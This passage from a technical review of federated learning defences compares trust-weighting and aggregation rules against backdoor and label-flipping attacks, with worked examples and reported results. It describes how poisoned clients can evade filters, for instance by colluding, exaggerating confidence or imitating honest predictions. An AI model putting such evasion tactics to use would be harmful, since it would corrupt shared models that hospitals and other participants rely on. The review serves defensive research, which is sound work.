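| Fashion-MNIST | 8.3 / 58.3 | 98.3 / 98.3 | 40.0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| CIFAR-10 | 26.7 / 56.7 | 100 / 96.7 | 0 / 20.3 | 0 / 0 |
| Kather | 41.6 / 91.7 | 86.7 / 51.6 | 19.4 / 7.2 | 0 / 0 |

Krum often did worse than no defence. It adopts a single client's update each round, so if it selects an attacker, that attacker determines the whole result.

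Wang and colleagues also tested backdoors with an added visual trigger, as well as two attacks in which three of ten clients tried to lower the model's accuracy in general. Under the general attack designed against Krum, accuracy on Kather was 76.4% with FLARE, 69.0% with FedAvg and 11.6% with FLTrust. On Fashion-MNIST, FLTrust was slightly more accurate than FLARE, at 91.2% against 90.9%.

Even without attackers, FLARE lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 69.6% to 67.0%, perhaps because the uneven weights discard useful updates. On the other two datasets, accuracy fell by less than one point. The defence took 3.2 seconds with ten clients and 28.3 seconds with 50, which is acceptable for a group of hospitals but would become slow if thousands of phones took part in each round.

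The journal version by Wang, Zhang and colleagues, also titled *FLARE*, adds a test on census records, where the model predicts whether a person earns more than $50,000. The attacker controlled the targeted predictions in 12 of 20 rounds without a defence and in none with FLARE. The researchers also adapted the method to an object detector and showed that it removed a backdoor that made the detector label civilian cars as military, though they illustrate this with only four cars.

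### A backdoor defence based on logits

In *Trusted Aggregation (TAG)*, Lavond, Cheng and Li (2024) found that backdoored and honest models produce clearly different logits on clean data, especially for the class the attacker wants the model to predict. Their method looks for backdoors by comparing each client's logits with those of the latest shared model instead of other clients' logits, and uses one trusted client to decide how much difference is normal.

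The trusted client trains on clean data, and the other clients train on their own data. The server then runs all the new models and the previous shared model on the trusted client's data. For each class, it computes the Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance between each client's logits and the shared model's. This is the largest gap between their cumulative distributions, which give the share of logits below each threshold. Like MMD, it doesn't depend on which input produced which logit.

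A client's score is its largest distance for any class, $\max_c v_c$. An average would dilute a change that mainly affects the target class. The server excludes clients whose score exceeds

$$\hat\tau=\alpha\,\max_c v_c^{(T)},$$

where $T$ is the trusted client and $\alpha$ allows for honest clients that change the model more than the trusted one does. Lavond and colleagues also smooth this cut-off, since an attacker could otherwise slip through by luck in some rounds.

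They justify values of $\alpha$ up to 2 with a small proof. If the distance for each class is equally likely to take any value from zero to some maximum, the largest possible score is at most twice the expected score. They acknowledge that real distances may not follow this pattern. Because a Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance can't exceed 1, a trusted client with a score of 0.5 would let every other client through if $\alpha=2$ and there were no smoothing.

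Lavond and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (which has 100 classes) and STL-10 (which has larger images). The two CIFAR federations each had 100 clients, ten of which took part in each round. Attackers made up 10%, 20% or 40% of the participants in every round. They stamped a small patch on 10% of their images and relabelled them as the target class. One attack split the trigger among several clients, and the other, Neurotoxin, placed the backdoor in parameters that honest clients rarely change.

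Lavond and colleagues plot the backdoor's success rate over time and report that TAG neutralised the backdoor on all three datasets, even with 40% attackers, without a significant loss of accuracy. FLTrust sometimes delayed the attacks but didn't stop them, and neither did taking the median of each parameter or averaging after removing extreme values. The results are good evidence that TAG's filter kept out enough attackers, but they don't show how many honest clients it excluded.

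The cut-off comes from a client that the server already trusts, so it doesn't require an honest majority. But the method assumes that the shared model is still clean. If a backdoor gets in once, it becomes part of the reference, and attackers may need only small changes to maintain it. Lavond and colleagues also concede that different models can produce similar outputs, in which case their filter could miss an attacker that comparing parameters would catch.

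### Recent methods with a single reference

Two methods from 2026 also compare clients with a reference model instead of with each other. Pérez-Corral, Mestre and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Atypical Clients in Federated Learning via Representation-Level Divergence*, record which of a network's units are active for each of 128 probe inputs. For every pair of inputs, they calculate the share of units in a layer that are in the same state. A client's divergence $D_c$ measures how much these shares differ from the shared model's, with more emphasis on early layers. The server then computes

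$$z_c=\frac{D_c-\mathrm{median}(D)}{\mathrm{MAD}(D)+\varepsilon},$$

where MAD is the median absolute difference from the median and $\varepsilon$ prevents division by zero. Medians keep a few extreme clients from distorting the scale.

In tests with ten clients, one had noisy, rotated or blurred images, and its score was consistently well above the others'. But when the researchers made the clients' data very different from one another's without corrupting any of it, some clients also kept deviating from the shared model. The experiments included no attackers.

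In *When Does Trust Help?* (2026), the server trains a reference model on at least 1,024 clean examples of its own. Each client's score combines the cosine similarity between its representations and the reference model's, the similarity of their logits, and the client's accuracy on the server's data. With $N$ clients and an assumed $f$ attackers, the server keeps only the $N-2f$ highest-scoring clients. If it correctly assumes that three of ten clients are malicious, it keeps four and rejects at least three honest ones.

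Comparing clients with a trusted reference removes the need for an honest majority, but a partly corrupted client can still resemble the reference. *Federated Art Chase* (2026) measured this for FLTrust, which compares each client's parameter update with a trusted one. With 30% of clients planting a backdoor, the mean trust score was 0.419 for honest clients and 0.219 for malicious ones. The malicious clients' share of the total weight fell from 34.3% under FedAvg to 18.2% under FLTrust, and the backdoor's success rate fell from 21.9% to 1.8%. The malicious clients kept this much weight because their updates still agreed with the trusted update in most directions. Part of the improvement came from FLTrust's separate limit on the size of each update.

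### A majority that resembles itself

Scores based on distances between clients depend on most clients being honest. *Hammer and Anvil* (2025) states this common assumption as a limit of $\lfloor (n-1)/2\rfloor$ malicious clients out of $n$, which is four when $n = 10$. The limit has to hold among the clients the server compares, so an honest majority in the whole federation isn't enough if the server samples only a few clients per round.

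FLARE became less effective when about 30% of clients were malicious, well below the theoretical limit. Wang, Zhang and colleagues attribute this to sampling. If the server picks ten of 50 clients at random and 15 of the 50 are malicious, attackers can be a majority of the ten. This happens in 3% of rounds, but the chance of it happening at least once in 20 rounds is 46%. The explanation is hard to reconcile with the experiment that shows the decline, because the paper describes that experiment as having 20 clients in total.

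A minority of colluders can also receive the most votes if the honest clients differ enough from each other. Suppose six honest hospitals have such different patients that any two hospitals' predictions are 0.5 apart, while four colluders send identical predictions that are 0.4 from each hospital's. This is possible because a prediction near the middle of a scattered group can be closer to every member than the members are to each other. Each hospital's five nearest neighbours are then the four colluders and one other hospital. Each colluder receives nine votes, while the hospitals receive an average of 2.3.

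Ye, Li and colleagues (2025) argue in *Breaking the Illusion* that honest clients form a dense group with attackers outside it only when the clients' data follow the same distribution. FLARE's test with non-IID data departed only mildly from this condition, since each client still had eight to ten of the ten classes. In that test, the backdoor succeeded on 1.6% of targeted images in one attack and 5% in the other. This shows that FLARE tolerates modest differences between clients, but not that it would work for hospitals with different specialties.

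Some defences instead treat similarity between clients as a sign of attack. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) explain in *Resisting Poisoning Attacks in Federated Learning via Dual-Domain Distance and Trust Assessment* that FoolsGold gives less weight to clients with very similar updates because it assumes they are colluding. That rule suits a federation where honest clients differ and attackers send near-copies, but attackers can avoid it by varying their updates. *FedREDefense* checks whether genuine training could have produced each update. It doesn't compare clients, so it requires neither an honest majority nor similar data.

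## How are confidence and agreement combined into one trust weight?

Entropy misses a client that is confidently wrong, and divergence can miss one that hedges. A server can use both by giving each client a weight that falls as either one rises:

$$w_k=\frac{e^{-a\bar H_k-b\bar D_k}}{\sum_j e^{-a\bar H_j-b\bar D_j}}.$$

Here $\bar H_k$ is client $k$'s mean entropy over the probe inputs, $\bar D_k$ is its mean divergence from the other clients, and the server chooses the constants $a$ and $b$. The denominator makes the weights sum to one. The ratio of $b$ to $a$ determines how the clients rank, while the size of the constants determines how unequal the weights are. This formula is a template, and the published methods described below use similar but not identical quantities.

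### Five clients and one probe input

Suppose five clients classify one probe input into one of three classes, and the first class is correct. Clients A, B and C are honest. D trained on data so noisy that its prediction is almost uniform, and E trained on flipped labels. The table uses natural logarithms and Jensen-Shannon (JS) divergence.

| Client | Prediction | Entropy | Mean JS divergence | Weight, $a=1$, $b=1$ | Weight, $a=1$, $b=5$ |
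|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70, 0.20, 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.095 | 20.8% | 23.3% |
| B | 0.60, 0.30, 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.093 | 18.9% | 21.4% |
| C | 0.80, 0.10, 0.10 | 0.64 | 0.116 | 23.9% | 24.6% |
| D | 0.34, 0.33, 0.33 | 1.10 | 0.088 | 15.5% | 17.9% |
| E | 0.10, 0.10, 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.249 | 20.9% | 12.7% |

The JS divergence of two predictions equals the entropy of their average minus the average of their entropies. For A and E, the average prediction is 0.40, 0.15 and 0.45, with an entropy of 1.010. Subtracting 0.720, the mean of their two entropies, gives a divergence of 0.290. A's divergences from B, C and D are 0.007, 0.010 and 0.072, so its mean divergence from all four peers is 0.095.

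Entropy alone ranks E level with C, the most confident honest client. Divergence alone ranks D first, because its almost uniform prediction lies between the others. Combining the two measures corrects both errors, but only with suitable constants. With $a=b=1$, E still gets more weight than A or B. Both corrupted clients rank below all three honest ones only when $b/a$ is between about 1.7 and 16. Above that range, D ranks above C. A server without labels has no direct way to find this range, which would also change with the clients and the probe data.

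Even a correct ranking undoes only part of the damage. The honest clients' average gives the correct class a probability of 0.70. Including D and E with equal weights lowers it to 0.51, and using the weights in the last column instead raises it to 0.56. Doubling both constants keeps the ranking, cuts E's weight to 7.7% and raises the probability to 0.61. But larger constants would also give less weight to an honest specialist that made E's prediction and was right.

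The server could instead make the weight proportional to $1/(\bar H_k\bar D_k)$, which needs no constants. This gives E 11.4%, about the same as before. But if E's model is more confident and predicts 0.01, 0.01 and 0.98, which a model trained on consistently flipped labels could easily do, its weight jumps to 38%, because an entropy near zero outweighs any amount of disagreement. With the same predictions, E's weight falls to 11.1% in the exponential formula with $b=5$. *GuardFed* (2025) also uses an exponential, to penalise updates that make the model less accurate for some subgroups than for others with the same correct label. It combines this penalty with a measure of the update's agreement with a trusted reference model.

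### Counting only confident votes

A server can also use confidence to decide which clients may vote, and agreement to decide which votes count. Feng, You and colleagues (2020), in *KD3A*, developed such a rule for domain adaptation, in which models trained on labelled data from several sources must work on unlabelled data from a new one. The sources correspond to clients and the new data to probe data. The server has every client's model and runs it on each probe input as follows:

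1. It removes clients whose highest class probability is below a threshold, for example 0.9.
2. It adds up the remaining predictions, picks the class with the largest total, and removes clients that prefer another class.
3. It averages the predictions of the clients that are left and records their number, $n$.

If no client passes the threshold, the server averages all the predictions but gives the result almost no weight in training.

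Feng and colleagues define the quality of a consensus as $n$ times its highest class probability, added up over the probe inputs. They call this total $Q$. A client's contribution is the amount by which $Q$ falls when the server leaves that client out:

$$\mathrm{CF}_k=Q(\text{all clients})-Q(\text{all clients except }k).$$

The client's weight is proportional to $N_k\,\mathrm{CF}_k$, where $N_k$ is the size of its dataset.

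None of the five clients in the example reaches 0.9. With a threshold of 0.5, D drops out for lack of confidence and E because the vote goes to the first class. The remaining three give a quality of 3 × 0.70 = 2.1. Without A it would be 2 × 0.70 = 1.4, so A contributes 0.7. B contributes 0.6 and C 0.8, while D and E contribute nothing. With datasets of equal size, the weights for A through E are 33%, 29%, 38%, 0 and 0. A client that passes both the threshold and the class vote contributes the probability it gave to the winning class, as long as leaving it out doesn't change which class wins.

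This rule gives both corrupted clients zero weight, which the exponential formula cannot do with any choice of constants. In experiments that included sources with wrong labels, Feng and colleagues found that irrelevant and malicious sources received low weights. The rule still depends on confident clients being mostly right. If three of the five clients had learned the same flipped labels, the honest clients would get zero weight instead.

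Labelled probe data would remove this dependence on the majority. *FedGEMS* (2021) uses the labels for inputs that the server's own model gets wrong. It ignores clients that also predict the wrong label and gives more weight to the remaining clients with lower entropy. In the example, E would be excluded even if most clients agreed with it. D would stay in with a low weight, because its 0.34 for the correct class is just higher than its 0.33 for each of the others.

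Other methods replace one or both ingredients:

- In *Whom to Trust?* (2025), each client sends its predicted class for every probe input and a confidence score for each prediction. The label with the highest confidence-weighted total wins. Agreement therefore affects the labels, but a client that keeps losing the vote doesn't lose weight.
- Kim, Shin and colleagues (2022), in *FedRN*, address wrong labels by finding each client a few reliable neighbours, using a score based on their expertise and their similarity to that client. The neighbours' models then help the client pick out its correctly labelled examples. On three datasets, this significantly improved accuracy compared with earlier robust methods.
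- *Confidence-aware Personalized Federated Learning via Variational Expectation Maximization* (2023) applies the same idea to parameters. A client's confidence falls with the uncertainty of its parameters and with their distance from the shared model. The method attributes that distance to differences between clients' data, not to corruption.

RHFL+, which *Federated Learning and Class Imbalances* (2026) describes, multiplies a client's estimated label quality by its learning efficiency to get a confidence $F_k$. With $K$ clients, the unnormalised weight is

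$$\frac{1}{K-1}+\eta\,\frac{F_k}{\sum_j |F_j|},$$

where $\eta$ controls how much confidence matters. The constant first term guarantees every client some influence. With ten clients and $\eta=1$, a client with zero confidence still gets 5.3% of the total weight, more than half of an equal share. Each client also calculates its own $F_k$ and uploads it, so the server has to trust the number.

### A trust score for every pair of clients

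So far, each client has had one weight that applies to everyone. Each client $i$ can instead choose how much to trust each client $j$, which gives a matrix of weights $w_{ij}$. If each row sums to one, the matrix is row-stochastic, and client $i$ can use its row to average everyone's predictions.

In 1974, the statistician Morris DeGroot used such a matrix to model how a group of experts reaches agreement. Each expert repeatedly replaces its opinion with a weighted average of all the opinions. If the weights are all positive and don't change, the opinions converge, and each expert's initial opinion has a fixed influence on the result. These influences $\pi$ satisfy $\pi W=\pi$, where $W$ is the trust matrix. If one of two experts gives itself 90% of its trust and the other divides its trust equally between them, the first has five sixths of the influence. A client can therefore gain influence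 by placing most of its trust in itself, even if the other clients don't trust it especially highly.

*Test-time collective prediction* (Mendler-Dünner, Guo and colleagues, 2021) applies this model to regression, where models predict a number. To predict a new case, each client picks the most similar cases in its own labelled data and tests every other client's model on them. Its trust in client $j$ is proportional to $1/\mathrm{MSE}_{ij}$, the inverse of the mean squared error of client $j$'s model on those cases. The clients then average their predictions repeatedly until they agree. A model can therefore have a lot of influence on predictions for one kind of patient and little for another.

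With enough data, and if inputs relate to outcomes in the same way for all clients, the final weights approach the inverse of each model's true error. This is the best weighting for predictions whose errors are independent and average zero. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues also prove that a client's influence lies between the lowest and the highest trust that any client, including itself, places in it. Each client checks its peers against labels, so the method needs neither entropy nor agreement. But it needs labelled cases similar to the new one, which a client may not have.

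### Similarity weighted by confidence

Fan, Mendler-Dünner and Jaggi (2023), in *Collaborative Learning via Prediction Consensus*, adapted the approach to classification and removed the need for labels when computing trust. Their method is the closest published match to the combination of confidence and agreement. There is no server. Every client sends its class probabilities for the probe data to all the others, and client $i$ calculates

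$$\gamma_{ij}=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{1}{H(q_i(x_m))}\cos\bigl(q_i(x_m),q_j(x_m)\bigr),\qquad w_{ij}=\frac{\gamma_{ij}}{\sum_l\gamma_{il}},$$

where $\cos$ is cosine similarity. It labels the probe data with the weighted average $\psi_i=\sum_j w_{ij}q_j$. It then trains to reduce the loss on its private data plus $\lambda$ times the cross-entropy between its predictions on the probe data and these labels. The clients repeat the procedure every round, with $\lambda=0.5$ in all the experiments.

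The paper's main text says that similarity counts more where the other client, $j$, is confident, but the formula contains only the entropy of the evaluating client, $i$. The appendix also uses the entropy of $i$. It assumes that a good client judges similarity better on inputs where it is confident, so a bad client gets a smaller share of the total similarity on those inputs than on others. Under that assumption, it proves that entropy weighting lowers the good client's trust in the bad one.

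This difference affects how a client could game the score. With only one probe input, the evaluating client's entropy cancels out, and client A from the example gives 24.7% of its trust to itself, 24.3% to B, 24.4% to C, 19.6% to D and 7.0% to E. If E raises its confidence to 98% without changing its answer, A's trust in it falls to 3.8%. If the formula used the other client's entropy, the same change would raise E's share from 8.8% to 22.4%. The published formula therefore doesn't reward exaggerated confidence. To gain A's trust, E's predictions have to resemble A's on the inputs where A is confident, but E can imitate those predictions because every client receives them.

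The formula does not directly penalize a peer that is unsure about everything. D gets almost an equal share of A's trust. If the five clients repeatedly averaged their predictions with these weights, D would have 21.8% of the influence, more than A or C. The problem is smaller with more classes and more confident clients. For example, a uniform prediction over ten classes has a cosine similarity of only 0.32 with a fully confident one.

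Inverse entropy also has no upper limit. An input with an entropy of 0.01 counts a hundred times as much as one with an entropy of 1, so a client may base its trust mainly on the few inputs where it is most confident. This is a problem if the client is overconfident. A client with flipped labels will judge its peers mainly on the inputs where it is most certain of its wrong answers.

### When the clients reach consensus

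Fan and colleagues prove that the clients' predictions on the probe data eventually become identical. The theorem assumes that:

- all trust weights are positive and each row sums to one;
- the models are overparameterised, meaning that they can fit their training data perfectly;
- there is no concept shift, meaning that the probability of each label for a given input is the same in every client's data and in the distribution that the probe data come from.

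Under the last two assumptions, a model can fit both its private labels and the shared probe labels. Each round then multiplies the old predictions by the trust matrix to get the new ones, as in DeGroot's model. The product of enough such matrices has identical rows, so every client ends up with the same weighted average of the initial predictions.

When the matrix changes from round to round, the argument for agreement works if the weights stay above some fixed minimum. Positive weights alone are not enough, because clients' trust in each other could shrink towards zero so fast that they stop moving before they agree.

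The theorem guarantees agreement, but not that the agreed labels are correct. Its assumptions also exclude wrong labels. If a client labels every cat as a dog, the probability of "dog" for a cat picture is higher in its data than in other clients' data, which is a concept shift. The theorem applies more naturally to clients that are bad because they have little data or few relevant examples. Agreement on the probe data doesn't imply agreement on other inputs.

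Fan and colleagues also give conditions under which a single bad client has the least influence on the consensus. In every round before consensus, the other clients must each trust it less than they trust anyone else, and the total trust it receives, including its own trust in itself, must be the lowest. The proof shows that multiplying two matrices with these properties gives another matrix with the same properties. The result assumes that the score already ranks the bad client last. Even with the least influence, the bad client could still have almost a tenth of the total in a federation of ten.

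With several bad clients, the conditions are stricter:

- Every good client must receive more total trust than any bad one.
- For any pair of a good and a bad client, the good clients must favour the good one by more than the bad one favours itself over it.
- Every client, including the bad ones, must trust good clients at least as much as it trusts any bad client other than itself.

Two clients with the same flipped labels would probably violate the last condition, because their predictions would be more similar to each other's than to an honest client's. The result therefore offers little protection against identical errors or collusion.

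Once all predictions agree, every cosine similarity is 1 and all clients trust each other equally. Fan and colleagues see this as a safeguard, because no client keeps an unusually high weight that it could use to manipulate the labels. But the score doesn't account for past errors, so a client that was wrong for many rounds gets an equal weight as soon as its predictions match the others' on the probe data.

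### How much the weighting helps

Fan and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with ten clients each, and on Fed-ISIC, a set of skin lesion images from six hospitals. The clients had non-IID data and first trained alone for five rounds so that their predictions would be good enough to compare. In one set of experiments, two clients had all their training labels flipped. The table gives accuracy in per cent, averaged over three runs. For Fed-ISIC it is balanced accuracy, which weights every class equally. Equal trust means a plain average of the predictions.

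| Dataset | Equal trust, no flipped labels | Weighted trust, no flipped labels | Equal trust, two flipped clients | Weighted trust, two flipped clients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 61.8 | 61.2 | 59.6 | 60.8 |
| CIFAR-100 | 31.1 | 30.8 | 28.5 | 30.6 |
| Fed-ISIC | 29.0 | 29.1 | 24.7 | 26.9 |

With flipped labels, the trust weights improved accuracy by only 1.2, 2.1 and 2.2 points. There was little accuracy to recover, because two clients with flipped labels lowered the plain average's accuracy by only 2.2 to 4.3 points. The weights recovered about half of this loss on CIFAR-10 and Fed-ISIC and most of it on CIFAR-100. Without flipped labels, they made almost no difference. On CIFAR-100 with flipped labels, FedDyn, which combines parameters and has no trust scores, did slightly better than the trust weights, with 30.8% accuracy.

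During training on one of the datasets, the two clients with flipped labels received the least total trust of all ten, so the score identified them. The accuracy figures cover only the clients with correct labels, which is reasonable if the aim is to protect those clients. But Fan and colleagues measured accuracy on the same probe inputs that the clients had labelled together and trained on, so the results are weaker evidence of how well the models would do on new images.

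They also tested honest clients with weak models by giving half of the clients a simple linear classifier. Weighting by trust consistently beat plain averaging and having each client train alone. On CIFAR-100, the weak clients trusted the strong ones more than the strong ones trusted them, an asymmetry that a single score per client could not represent.

All of this assumes that clients report their predictions honestly, as Fan and colleagues acknowledge. They expect, but didn't test, that deliberately false predictions would prevent a consensus instead of producing a harmful one, because honest clients' private labels would pull them away from it. An attacker might also choose false predictions only for inputs unlike anything in the honest clients' data, where those clients' private labels would do little to counter them.

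### FedAgain and Tri-LLM

Two methods from 2026 seem to combine similar signals, but they measure different things. Reyes-Amezcua, Lopez-Tiro and colleagues (2026), in *FedAgain*, developed a trust score for hospitals that train a model to identify kidney stones from images. It replaces entropy with a loss $E_k$ and divergence between predictions with a distance between parameters $D_k$:

$$T_k=\frac{1}{E_kD_k+\varepsilon}.$$

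To obtain $E_k$, each client tests the shared model on its own labelled validation data before training and reports the loss. $D_k$ is the Euclidean distance between the client's parameters after training and the shared model's. The server divides each $T_k$ by the sum of all clients' $T_k$ values to get the weights. A client therefore gets a high weight if the shared model already works well on its data and training changes the parameters little.

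Multiplying the two measures creates the same problem as in the five-client example. In the paper's illustration, a client with a loss of 0.25 and a distance of 0.8 gets a score of about 5, with $\varepsilon=0.001$. A client that returns the shared model unchanged has a distance of zero and gets a score of 1,000. If the other nine clients each score 5, this client gets about 96% of the weight, and the shared model hardly improves. A client that reports a loss of zero would have the same effect.

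Reyes-Amezcua and colleagues simulated ten clients, some with noisy, blurred or otherwise degraded images. The table shows accuracy in per cent, averaged over seven sets of kidney stone images. The corruption becomes more severe as the share of corrupted clients rises. The median rule takes the middle value of each parameter, and Bulyan selects updates that are close together, then removes extreme values.

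| Corrupted clients | FedAvg | Median | Bulyan | FedAgain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 75.3 | 74.0 | 76.0 | about 75 |
| 30% | 69.6 | 74.7 | 73.6 | 72.7 |
| 40% | 68.1 | 75.1 | 64.6 | 72.9 |

FedAgain clearly beat FedAvg when many clients were corrupted, but the median did better than both. As Reyes-Amezcua and colleagues describe it, the median uses every client's value, so the server does not need to know how many clients are malicious. They object that it does, but that is true only of some other robust rules. In a separate test with 30% of clients corrupted and each client specialising in a few kinds of stone, FedAgain was no more accurate than FedAvg (75.0% against 75.3%).

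These results don't show whether two signals are better than one. The paper calls its CIFAR-10 and MNIST tests ablation studies, which normally remove one part of a method at a time, but these tests compare the complete method with FedAvg. The loss may also have contributed little because, according to the experimental description, only the clients' training images were corrupted, and a loss measured on clean validation images can't reveal that corruption.

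In *Tri-LLM Cooperative Federated Zero-Shot Intrusion Detection with Semantic Disagreement and Trust-Aware Aggregation*, Jamshidi, Abdul-Wahab and colleagues (2026) train a shared model to recognise attacks on computer networks. GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and LLaMA-3-8B each turn written descriptions of each type of attack into a vector. The average of the three vectors represents that type of attack, and clients train the shared model to map network traffic close to the average vector for the correct type.

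Despite the title, "semantic disagreement" plays no part in the clients' weights. It is the average distance between the three language models' vectors for an attack, and it helps to estimate whether a piece of traffic belongs to an unknown type of attack. A client's trust depends only on its own training loss $L_i$:

$$\tau_i=\frac{1}{L_i+\varepsilon},\qquad u_i\leftarrow\gamma u_i+(1-\gamma)\tau_i.$$

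The second formula averages the score over rounds, so one bad round doesn't ruin a client's reputation. The server then divides each $u_i$ by the total. The score uses loss instead of entropy and has no term for agreement with other clients. Each client reports its own loss, and Jamshidi and colleagues state that the method assumes honest reports and offers no full guarantee against Byzantine clients.

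The paper measures "trust entropy", the entropy of the clients' weights, not their predictions. It falls when the server concentrates its trust on fewer clients. Over six rounds, it fell by only about 0.00024. If the weights started out equal, as the algorithm specifies, a typical client's weight changed by about 2%, for example from 10% to 10.2%. Weights this close to equal can't do much to limit a bad client. The paper also reports higher accuracy when trust entropy is higher, the opposite of what one would expect if concentrating trust helped.

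Jamshidi and colleagues report 82.8% accuracy on attack types absent from training, but that figure depends on similarity to the attack vectors and doesn't test the trust weights. The paper also gives a mean cosine similarity of 1.47 for correct predictions and 1.12 for incorrect ones. Cosine similarity can't exceed 1, so there is an error somewhere in the underlying measurements.

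## Do the scores mistake unusual honest clients for corrupted ones?

In the five-client example, the client that disagreed with the others was wrong. A client can also disagree because it is the only one that is right, and the server may be unable to tell the two cases apart.

### Two federations with identical predictions

Suppose ten hospitals classify 100 unlabelled lung scans as healthy, pneumonia or a rare disease. On 90 scans, all ten confidently predict healthy. On the other ten, nine hospitals give pneumonia a probability of 0.90 and the other classes 0.05 each, while the tenth hospital gives 0.90 to the rare disease. Two different situations could produce these predictions:

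- The ten scans show the rare disease. Only the tenth hospital treats it, and the others have never seen it and mistake it for pneumonia.
- The ten scans show pneumonia, and the tenth hospital's training labels call pneumonia the rare disease.

The server receives the same 1,000 probability vectors either way, so any score that depends only on these vectors, whether it uses entropy, divergence, votes or a combination, must give the tenth hospital the same value. More rounds don't help if the hospitals' data stay the same. More pneumonia scans in the probe data could expose this labelling error, but not an error that affects only an unusual form of pneumonia.

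Weighting all clients equally doesn't solve the problem, because a plain average gives the rare disease a probability of only 13.5% on the disputed scans. The rare disease becomes the top prediction only if the tenth hospital gets more than half of the weight. With that much weight, the hospital would also overrule the other nine when its labels are wrong and theirs are right.

*A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (Prelec, Seung and McCoy, 2017) proves a similar result for human voters. It constructs two yes-or-no questions. In both, two thirds of people answer yes with a confidence of 2/3, and the rest answer no with a confidence of 5/6. Everyone reasons perfectly from their own evidence, but the correct answer is no to one question and yes to the other, so no rule that uses only votes and confidences can get both right.

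"A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem" proposes asking people how they expect others to vote, then choosing the answer that is more popular than predicted. People who wrongly believe that Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania expect nearly everyone to agree, while those who know that it is Harrisburg expect to be outnumbered. Across 490 questions, this rule made 21.3% fewer errors than majority voting. However, an ordinary classifier doesn't predict other clients' answers, and a dishonest client could make up those predictions.

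*The hybrid confirmation tree* (2026) notes that agreement is evidence of correctness only when individual accuracy is above chance. In the first situation, the nine hospitals are wrong on every disputed scan, so their agreement on those scans is not evidence that they are right. *The Surprising Effectiveness of SP Voting with Partial Preferences* (2024) states that when experts are a minority, no method that only combines opinions can recover the truth.

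A few correctly labelled scans of the disputed kind would show whose predictions are right. Counts of each client's training examples per class would also help, by showing that nine hospitals had never seen the rare disease, but clients could misreport these counts. *Enabling Trustworthy Federated Learning via Remote Attestation for Mitigating Byzantine Threats* (2025) uses attestation, in which a device proves what software it is running. This can rule out invented predictions, but a hospital that runs the correct software on wrong labels would still pass.

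### Confidence about unfamiliar classes

The nine hospitals' confident mistakes are a normal result of training. For example, a client might have only images of cats and trucks in a task that also includes dogs. Training lowers its dog logit on every example, because "dog" is never the correct label. A dog has fur and legs like a cat, so the model's cat logit for a dog might be 6 and its truck logit −2, with the dog logit lower still. Softmax then gives cat a probability above 99.9%, and the entropy is close to zero.

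In *CRAD*, Bilbeisi, Fan and colleagues (2026) call confidence a "poor proxy for correctness" under distribution shift, when a model is applied to data unlike its training data. Federated clients whose data contain different classes face this shift on much of the probe data.

### Robust rules can fail without attackers

Rules that look for a typical client can also discard useful information when every client is honest. *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing* (Karimireddy, He and Jaggi, 2020) gives an example in which about half of the clients send 1 and the rest send −1. The average is close to 0, but Krum and the median return either 1 or −1.

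Karimireddy and colleagues trained a model on MNIST with 20 clients and no attackers, giving each successive digit fewer images than the last. When clients had different digits, plain averaging reached 98.8% accuracy. Krum reached 89.9%, the median of each parameter 80.4%, and the geometric median, which minimises the total distance to all updates, 82.6%. These last three methods all reached at least 97.7% when the clients' data followed the same distribution. The researchers attribute the lower accuracy to models that learned only the two or three most common digits.

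If a share $\delta$ of clients is malicious and honest updates typically differ by a distance $\rho$, even the best possible rule has a worst-case squared error of order $\delta\rho^2$. Doubling the distance between honest updates therefore quadruples this error. *Fixing by Mixing* (2023) explains intuitively that a server can confuse a malicious update with a correct one from a client with outlying data. *Robust Distributed Learning* (2023) concludes that meaningful guarantees require a limit on how much honest clients differ.

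Karimireddy and colleagues reduce the differences between honest clients by averaging random groups of $s$ clients before applying a robust rule. This cuts the variance between honest groups by a factor of $s$, but can raise the share of groups with an attacker by the same factor. The server also evaluates groups, so it can no longer give each client its own trust score.

### Weighting by familiarity

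Kovalchuk and colleagues base weights on how familiar an input looks to each client. Client $i$ fits a Gaussian distribution to its logits for each class $k$ in $\mathcal C_i$, the set of classes it has. It averages these distributions into a density model, which gives every probe input $x$ a log-likelihood and a weight:

$$\ell_i(x)=\log\frac{1}{|\mathcal C_i|}\sum_{k\in\mathcal C_i}\mathcal N\bigl(z_i(x);\mu_{i,k},\sigma_{i,k}^2\bigr),\qquad w_i(x)=\frac{e^{\tau\ell_i(x)}}{\sum_j e^{\tau\ell_j(x)}}.$$

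Here $z_i(x)$ is the client's logit vector, and $\mu_{i,k}$ and $\sigma_{i,k}^2$ are the means and variances of its logits for class $k$. The temperature $\tau$ controls how unequal the weights are. Setting $\tau$ to 0 gives a plain average, and a very large $\tau$ selects the client with the highest likelihood.

Suppose the cat-and-truck client's cat logit for real cats averages 12, with a standard deviation of 1.5. The dog's cat logit of 6 is four standard deviations lower, which reduces the log-likelihood by 8. This difference is barely visible after softmax, because both logits give cat a probability close to 100%. The client's weight relative to the others falls by a factor of about 3,000 with $\tau=1$, but only by a factor of 7 in the smoothed version of the method, which uses $\tau=0.25$. Kovalchuk and colleagues introduced smoothing because the original weights were often concentrated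 on a few clients, especially early in training.

Familiarity can distinguish the two hospital cases. The specialist gets most of the weight on the rare disease because the other nine hospitals are unfamiliar with it, while the hospital with wrong pneumonia labels gets only about a tenth because all ten are familiar with pneumonia. But if only one client has a class and mislabels it, that client gets the same high weight as an honest specialist, because familiarity depends on which images a model was trained on, not on whether the labels were correct.

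Concentrating weight on a few clients has a cost. Kovalchuk and colleagues bound the combined prediction's mean squared error, relative to an ideal shared model, by

$$B_w^2+\sigma^2\bigl(\rho_c+(1-\rho_c)\chi\bigr),\qquad \chi=\mathbb E_x\sum_i w_i(x)^2.$$

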